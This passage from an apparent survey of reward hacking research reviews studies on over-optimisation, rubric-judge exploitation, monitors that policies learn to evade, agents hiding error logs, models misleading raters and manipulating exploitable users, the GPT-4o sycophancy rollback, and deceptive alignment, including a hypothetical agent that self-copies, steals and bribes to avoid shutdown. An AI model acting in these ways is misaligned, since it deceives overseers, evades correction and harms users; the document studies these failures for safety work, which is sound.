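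A trick that completely fools the reward model, such as the comments impersonating the judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, can produce errors of this kind. Such comments are rare before training, but an optimiser needs to find only one to start producing more.

### The curve of over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* is training so hard on a proxy that the proxy's score keeps rising while true value stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to know the "true" reward at every point, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons that the gold model had labelled, then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

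They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score is

for best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α sets how quickly the policy improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 samples. By d = 4, the policy is no better than at the start. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the gold score was predictable.

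Both improvement and over-optimisation took a larger divergence from the starting policy with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual precaution of penalising this divergence. The penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the number of comparisons to the formula. They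 used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

In all of this work, the gold score comes from a model. The experiments measure how far optimisation drives the proxy r(a) from the source of its labels, which in practice would be the assisted rating H(a), but not how far those ratings are from the considered judgement. A developer who followed such a law and bought more comparisons would not remove the shared mistake about malformed dates.

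### Rubrics and a stronger judge

By 2026, many developers were replacing the single score for open-ended work with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each task. For the time-zone bug, a rubric might give 5 points for returning the right day, 3 for adding a test and 2 for explaining the cause. A language model, called the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of points earned. A change that meets every criterion except the test would get 0.7.

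Several studies tested whether policies learn to exploit such judges, each using another model or a cleaner score as a check. No people rated the answers during training. The judge that supplied the reward and the stronger judge that exposed its mistakes were both language models, so a flaw that neither detected would not show up in the results.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. In each run the judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger models on about 92% of criteria. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same answers, and counted a point as undeserved only if all three rejected it.

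With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. As training went on, this judge credited the policy with meeting new criteria, and the share of those credits that were undeserved grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and did not grow.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. Most of the rest were loose matches, such as accepting a related idea in place of the right one. A person skimming a code change could easily make any of these mistakes.

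The rubric's flaws remained even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training with the stronger medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

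The rubrics probably explain part of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. An omission from the rubric acts like a mistake that every rater shares. A more accurate judge doesn't correct it, because that judge only applies the same incomplete list more faithfully.

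Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became under the policy when the rubric was hidden. This difference shrank as long as the policy was improving by the panel's standard, and in every run it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it gave no such warning.

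### Changing the criteria during training

A policy can learn a shortcut because the same criterion rewards that shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by removing a random part of each rubric at each step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regrade the model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept climbing to 72%. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, since it would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.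 They concede that the stronger judge's errors could also have changed as Qwen3-8B changed.

| Score from the stronger judge | No dropout | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, peak | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medical, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, peak | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average of steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from using it. Each condition had only one run.

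Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a neat summary and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group worked better in both subjects. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it increased the optimisation pressure on criteria the policy was already exploiting.

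*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately biased judge. The reward was the ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, a blessing or a favoured word. The researchers tracked the two parts separately to see when the policy began optimising for the bonus instead of the task.

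The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It learned to use favoured words and blessings by step 116. Early in training, these were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy took at least 460 steps to learn to use it. This suggests that the policy easily learns a shortcut that often accompanies good work, and a rater would have little reason to suspect it. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

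Wang and colleagues then built an agent that read the training logs without being told about the bias. It compared early answers with late ones, looked for a feature that had become more common, and searched for the step at which the change began. The best version found all six cases, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time each missed three of the six cases.

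### Monitors with random and systematic errors

A developer can also use a monitor to penalise exploitation during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could replace the function that tests its code. The monitor was either a language model that read the answer or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. With a simple penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

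For comparison, they simulated monitors by flipping some of the correct labels at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn. With the 90% simulated monitor, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The real monitors' mistakes depended on what the answer looked like, so the policy could learn to produce answers that the monitor tended to miss.

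A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how much accuracy it would lose during training. Four language models did about equally well on a fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The models' weaknesses also overlapped. In three runs against one monitor, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and three other language models that the policy had never trained against lost 30 to 34 points on the same answers. A developer who adds a second model as an independent check may find that the policy has already learned to evade it.

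A stronger penalty does not always work better. Light penalties did not stop the cheating, but when the penalty dominated the reward, evading the monitor became the main thing for the policy to learn. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended with a policy that gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the policy from shifting its internal activations to evade the probe, though the policy could still find cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Easier problems also reduced cheating, because honest work earned a reward more often. Without any monitor, the policy learned to cheat in all runs on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on the easy ones.

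Applying these lessons to two other tasks produced mixed results. On medical questions, the redesigned monitors reduced how often the policy agreed with patients' wrong guesses to about the rate seen when training did not reward such agreement. On short biographies, a better language-model monitor eliminated the learned habit of inventing facts, but the best probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method they tried removed the cheating entirely without some loss of performance. Unlike most developers, they also knew in advance which shortcut to look for.

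### Stopping to ask the expert again

Another remedy is to update the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes. Ye and Benton (2026) do this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, for work that experts can judge only in small amounts.

1. Train the policy against a cheap proxy, a language model that grades its work.
2. Every 50 steps, ask the expert to grade about 100 new samples.
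3. If the expert's score has clearly fallen, stop training and collect written feedback on fresh work.
4. Use the feedback to improve the proxy, then continue.

The expert was again a language model. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments. Training directly on the expert's grades gave the best possible result but took on the order of 100,000 grades. Ye and Benton measured each method that used fewer grades by the share of the improvement from direct training that it achieved.

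| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the expert's feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Only the method with new instructions stopped when the expert's score fell. It gained little after the first update, and on the plans it did no better than the unimproved proxy. The method that trained the proxy further updated it at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps and was far more successful. This suggests that the quality of the update matters more than stopping at exactly the right moment, though the two methods differed in too many other ways to be sure.

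A proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores lasted fewer than 200 steps after each update before the policy began to over-optimise it. One that learned from the expert's comments, without the scores, did as well as one that learned from both. The reward model can learn from a score of 3 that something is wrong with the date parser, but a comment about malformed dates can also help it detect the same flaw in other changes. Critiques that a rater has checked while reaching a rating could therefore also be useful training data for the reward model.

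The savings are large, but human experts would still need to spend a lot of time grading. The version of further training on the stories that used the fewest expert grades began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If each grade took 15 minutes, the first batch alone would take 750 hours. The experiment also used an expert much more capable than the policy, whereas assisted rating is meant for the reverse situation. Fresh feedback can keep r(a) close to H(a) as the policy changes, but it can't correct a mistake the expert keeps making.

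## Actions that look better to the rater than they are

A policy can learn to exploit a mistake that its rater makes consistently. Suppose the coding agent produces a sound fix in 40% of its honest attempts. Sound fixes get a rating of 8 and visibly broken ones get a 2, so honest attempts average 4.4. A shortcut that the programmer can't tell from a sound fix works in 90% of attempts, so it averages 7.4. Training makes higher-rated actions more common, so the agent uses the shortcut more often, even though nobody meant to reward concealment and the agent needs no wish to deceive. If the programmer could see the fault, the shortcut would get a 2 and training would eliminate it.

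### Judging from an incomplete log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who sees only part of what an agent did. The agent goes through a sequence of events s, and the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file. Several sequences can produce the same log, so the rater forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each sequence given that log. The log's apparent value is then the average true value under that belief:

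apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × U(s), summed over the possible sequences.

When the rater compares two logs, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values as the scores. A developer who fits an ordinary reward model to unlimited such choices recovers the apparent value, and training then maximises it. This rater has stable preferences and no trouble weighing probabilities, so Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

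In their first example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second package. Installing the driver is worth 1 point, installing the package is worth 10, and a failed attempt at the package loses 5 points. The agent can also turn off error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The example leaves some quantities open, so the table uses one possible set of values. The package installs successfully half the time, and a hidden failure is 1 point worse for the user than a visible one. A user who sees only the driver in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

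| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver only | 1 | −2 |
| Also tries the package and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Also tries the package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure leaves the user with a total of −4, and a hidden one leaves −5. But the user rates the hidden failure at −2, because its short log looks equally likely to conceal no failure (1) or a failure (−5). Training therefore selects the agent that hides errors, unless the user is more than 83% sure that a short log conceals a failure.

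Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They define a policy's *overestimation error* as the average amount by which the rater overrates its behavior, counting any underrating as zero. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than the truly best policy's. In the example, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't refer to the agent's intentions.

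### Spending effort to look good

The second failure, *overjustification*, occurs when a policy reduces the rater's underestimation but does less valuable work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan what to do next. A student who spends the full hour on the summary leaves the advisor better informed but has no time to plan.

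In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can add a numerical library. The standard log records only failures, while a detailed log also records successes. A successful installation is worth 5 points, a failed one loses 1, and the installation again works half the time. Suppose a detailed log of a success takes 1 point from the user, and a user who sees no mention of the library thinks there is only a 10% chance the agent installed it.

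| What the agent does next | True value added | Apparent value added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tries the library with the standard log | 2 | −0.25 |
| Tries the library with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to produce the detailed log, which the user would rather not read. If a more trusting user thinks there is over a 30% chance that silence means success, doing nothing looks best instead, and the agent gets credit for work it never attempted. The standard log is the best choice but doesn't look best at any level of trust, because it shows failures, while its successes look the same as doing nothing. A coding agent might similarly pad a three-line fix with explanations and tests that nobody needs.

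Lang and colleagues prove that a policy selected by training on apparent value must show at least one of these failures if it isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest apparent value. The proof assumes that each event always produces the same observation. On average, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

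There would be no gap if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because the rater could then work out the average value of that behaviour without looking at any logs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the agent's behaviour also changes during training.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

One proposed remedy is to treat each rating as a score for what the rater believed the action did. Suppose a programmer cares about two properties of a code change: whether it fixes a time-zone bug and whether it rejects malformed dates. They rate one change 8, believing it does both, and another 3, having seen that it only fixes the bug. A developer who knows these beliefs can infer that fixing the bug is worth 3 points and rejecting malformed dates is worth 5. If the first change also only fixes the bug, its corrected score is 3, even though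 the programmer never noticed the flaw.

This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If the programmer thought every change rejected malformed dates, the developer would learn only that the two properties are worth 8 points together. Lang and colleagues use *ambiguity* to mean the differences in value that would leave every rating unchanged. In the driver example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The developer can learn only an average of the two cases from the ratings, so the ratings are consistent with a reward model that gives an enormous score to succeeding with errors switched off. In another example, some reward models that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem.

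Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four versions of the installation examples, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected training found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

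Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events in a large software project. The follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), assumes instead that people think in features. A belief is then a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, and the rating is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person values the feature. The paper gives the example of an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball could reward grasping instead.

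The developer doesn't have a list of the rater's features either. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace the list if a linear formula translates that set into the rater's features and beliefs and no ambiguity remains. In their example, a hand must press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the rater sees the grid only from below. Some ambiguity remained when their model gave every position its own value, but it disappeared when they assumed that rotated and mirrored positions have the same value. For real tasks, they tentatively suggest taking the features from a large AI model's internal representations, but they have not tested this.

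The correction also requires somebody to know what the agent did. That is easy if the full log exists and the rater didn't see it. It is much harder if nobody has found the flaw in the date parser, because the developer must then get a model to disclose it.

### Raters who made more mistakes after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with real people whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. The study compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark.

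For the reading task, they trained one model on a reward model fitted to ratings of similar arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. The rule's results correlated with people's ratings almost as strongly as those ratings correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

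Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced each output.

| | Reading, task ratings | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
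| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

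Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes for the reading task both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The share of raters who got worse ranged from 71% in one reading condition to 90% in programming. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

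The trained reading models argued for wrong answers more consistently and supported them with more plausible evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own tests, and its incorrect programs often passed those tests. One such program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

The trained models fooled people who had played no part in their training, so the problem affected human ratings as well as the training reward. But the models had about seven billion parameters and are now several generations old, and the raters had no assistant and only minutes for each judgement. The programming experiment had just ten raters, and the rise in their errors was barely significant (p = 0.049). In the 2026 experiments with rubrics and debate, described earlier, newer models also learned to earn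 undeserved credit, but the judges were language models.

### Harm aimed at a few users

Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give, which are free to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, politics and decisions about risky behaviour.

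When all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users' self-destructive plans and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking task, the reservation system returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking.

Because real users aren't all so easily won over, Williams and colleagues made only some users exploitable in the conversations about personal problems and gave the rest sound judgement. Even when just 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from the context and behaved harmfully only towards them. It still did so when the context didn't describe them as gullible.

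Harmful advice is hard to notice when only exploitable users receive it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are exploitable. Sensible advice pleases 80% of ordinary users but only 20% of exploitable ones, while harmful advice pleases 80% of exploitable ones. Giving everyone sensible advice gets 78.8% approval. Giving the exploitable users harmful advice instead raises approval to 80%, which the developer sees as an improvement of 1.2 percentage points. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no exploitable users.

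Models trained this way often scored no worse than the original on published benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to please people by flattering or agreeing with them. When 2% of users were exploitable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These are also old models, and all the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions, so the study shows how training on exploitable feedback changes a model but not how common such feedback is. They also note that a model normally knows nothing about a paid rater, which makes raters harder to target. A coding agent may have more information, since a project's history can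 show how strictly its maintainers review.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem later appeared in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

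The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the effect worse.

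OpenAI had several checks in place before the release, and most of them favoured it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

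OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it also measured whether users liked the answers. A model trained to please users should do well in such a trial even if it is no more useful. The experts' vague unease was the only warning that didn't depend on users' approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would be a step towards rating with hindsight.

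OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the model's metrics are good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It did not say it would stop training on user feedback.

This account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own model. The company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that signal contributed. The episode does show that a model can pass its developer's tests and please trial users while getting worse in a way that became clear within days. A security hole that programmers overlook could go unnoticed for much longer than flattery, which anyone who reads the answers can see.

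### Whether assistance removes the problem or moves it

An assistant that reads the full log can tell the user about hidden failures, and it can remove the incentive to hide them without catching every one. In the driver example, the agent scores −4 for a visible failure. For a hidden failure, it scores −2 if the assistant misses it and −5 if the assistant reports it. Hiding failures therefore lowers the agent's average score if the assistant catches more than two-thirds of the hidden ones.

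That threshold rises if the user takes the assistant's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If silence lowers the user's estimate of the chance of a hidden failure to 20%, a missed failure looks like −0.2 to the user, and the assistant must catch more than 79% of hidden failures. Help can therefore backfire if it reassures the user more than its accuracy justifies.

Both thresholds assume that the assistant misses failures at random. Suppose there are five ways to hide a failure, and the assistant always catches four of them and never the fifth. In a test that used all five equally, it would catch 80% of the failures, just above the higher threshold. But the fifth way would still earn a higher rating every time, so training would teach the agent to use it. A developer choosing an assistant should therefore check its catch rate for each kind of fault and worry most about the lowest.

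Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to screen conversations and keep harmful ones out of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This was arguably less harmful, since a user who gives up on a trip is better off than one who arrives to find no room, but it seemed harder to detect.

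In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the screening model recognised most of the harmful examples, but the trained model still learned to behave harmfully. It had apparently generalised from borderline conversations that the screening let through. So even if an assistant catches every clear case, a policy may still learn harmful behaviour from the milder ones it misses.

Tests with planted flaws may not reveal these weaknesses. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. They also note that few studies of AI assistance test it on misleading errors.

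Assistance did better in the debate-training experiment at Google DeepMind, where a critic kept the policy's accuracy from collapsing. This may be partly because the critic trained alongside the policy, whereas the screening model in the booking task stayed fixed. The two studies differ in many other ways, and language models did the judging in both.

Assistance can also succeed without catching every fault if it makes honest work the easiest way to earn a high rating. In the opening example, the shortcut earned 7.4 and honest attempts earned 4.4. If the only faults the assistant missed were so hard to produce that the agent succeeded in just 20% of attempts, those attempts would earn 3.2 on average, and the agent would earn higher ratings by writing sound fixes.

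None of these experiments trained a policy on AI-assisted ratings and then measured how many faults the assisted raters missed. The book-summary and quotation studies described earlier trained on assisted ratings, but had no matching system trained on unaided ones. Adding one condition to Wen and colleagues' design could fill this gap. One policy would learn from unaided ratings and another from assisted ratings, and assisted raters would judge both. If they approved more of the second policy's wrong answers, training on assisted ratings would have shifted at least some of the problem to faults the assistant can't detect. Comparing both policies' answers with known correct ones would show whether the second policy also made fewer mistakes overall.

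## What the trained model does in situations nobody rated

Even if the programmer and an assistant rated all 10,000 of the coding agent's training changes correctly, the rules "submit changes that are good" and "submit changes that the programmer approves" would both fit the ratings perfectly. The agent's behaviour would show which rule it learned only when it had a chance to get a bad change approved.

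### Two explanations of a perfect record

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical company that trains a coding system on programmers' comparisons of its changes and gives it access to the internet. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button, which accepts a change. For a long time, it does this best by writing useful changes. Once it understands that researchers would shut it down for misbehaving, it secretly runs copies of itself on other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click the button. Its goal is the click itself, whereas the approval-directed agents described earlier follow a prediction of their overseer's considered judgement. Shah and colleagues think the story is quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

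*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. A model has a goal in this sense if its behaviour performs some task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is still capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get the model to do it. An agent that just gets stuck has a different and usually less harmful problem.

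Rohin Shah used two versions of the coding story to show how hard it is to say what went wrong. In the first, programmers judge every change correctly during training, but after release the system forces people to spend their days merging useless print statements. In the second, the system also noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes to trick the programmers.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify the failures in both stories. Most called the shorter story "outer misalignment", which roughly means training rewarded the wrong thing. Almost all called the longer one "inner misalignment", which means the model learned something other than what training rewarded. These answers are hard to reconcile because the longer story only adds information to the shorter one.

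We could classify the failures consistently by asking whether the feedback during training was good. Shah points out that the answer depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback only has to reward good changes and not bad ones, the programmers gave good feedback in both versions. If it must also reward good reasons, they gave bad feedback in the longer version, because they rewarded changes that the system wrote to deceive them. The shorter version is then ambiguous, since it doesn't mention the system's reasons.

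To meet the stricter standard, an assistant would have to report on the agent's reasons as well as its code. True value, considered judgement and assisted rating are all measures of the code change itself, so a programmer can correctly rate a sound fix 8 without learning why the agent wrote it.

### Why good ratings might be enough

Paul Christiano has outlined an argument that good assisted ratings would produce a model that tries to act well.

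1. The developer trains the model by evaluating a random sample of its decisions.
2. AI assistants help with the evaluation.
3. The evaluation is good enough that any action the model knows people would dislike on reflection would predictably get a low reward.
4. As far as the model can tell, the training signal therefore ranks actions by how good they are.
5. Training therefore selects a model that is trying to produce good actions.

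The third step does not require the raters to be perfectly accurate. If nobody, including the agent, knows about a hole in the date parser, a high rating for that change does not teach the agent to hide holes.

Christiano names two main ways the argument could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, which is the problem assistants are meant to solve. Or training might produce a *deceptively aligned* model, which earns high rewards only because doing so serves its own long-term aims, and which pursues those aims once it is in situations unlike those in training.

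One objection is that the model might learn to plan years ahead when its overseers can judge only the next few days. Christiano replies that whatever lets the model plan further ahead should also help the overseers' AI assistants, because he would train both on the same data as parts of one network. This reply is reasonable, but it concerns how well the assistants can judge plans, not why a model with perfect ratings would aim at goodness rather than approval.

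If the ratings rank actions by how good they are, a model that chooses actions only for their ratings will rank them in the same order as a model that chooses them for how good they are. Training can still favour one of these models, for example because its rule is easier to learn, but this doesn't follow from the ranking.

### Why the approval-seeker might win

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that human feedback would favour a model that works out what gets rewarded. Raters make systematic mistakes, and a model that predicts them can get more reward than one that is always honest. Suppose 100 of the agent's 10,000 tasks each allow a bad change that the programmer would rate above any good one. An agent that aims at approval gets the same ratings as an honest agent on the other 9,900 tasks and higher ratings on those 100, so training favours it.

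Better ratings can remove this advantage. If an assistant exposes all 100 bad changes, the approval-seeking agent earns less than the other agent as long as it still expects the programmer to miss the flaws. But it can adapt by predicting what the programmer will approve with the assistant's help, much as the human simulator described earlier learns to match its raters' labels. The two agents then earn the same reward.

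Hubinger's argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* doesn't depend on rating mistakes. He considers most current language models fairly well aligned. In early 2024, he estimated a 20–25% chance that catastrophic misalignment would come from reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company.

He argues that such tasks reward gathering money and influence, and that enough training on them will probably produce agents with coherent long-term goals. Most such agents would want to appear aligned to keep their goals until after training. Once an agent is behaving as if it were aligned, training based only on outcomes creates no pressure to change its goals.

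Hubinger thought in late 2025 that developers had not yet done much training of this kind. He gave a lower chance, 10–15%, that reinforcement learning would select a harmful character, or *persona*, that the model had learned from text. He thinks developers can already detect the harmful personas seen so far, because the models' written reasoning reveals them. He expects more capable models to be better at imitating a superintelligent AI, including a misaligned one that hides its aims. These percentages are his personal estimates.

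### Running past the coin

The early experiments used simple agents whose developers could write down exactly what they wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in simple video games and then changed the games. Shah and colleagues added their own examples, including the last two in the table.

| Training | New situation | What the agent did |
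|---|---|---|
| A coin is always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is somewhere else | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Cheese is always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese is somewhere else | Went to the top right corner |
| Opening chests earns a reward, and keys are scarce | Keys are plentiful | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |
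| Apples earn a reward, and monsters are nearly always present | The monsters are gone | Kept picking up shields at the expense of apples |
| A partner visits coloured spheres in the right order | The partner visits them in the wrong order | Followed the partner and kept collecting penalties |

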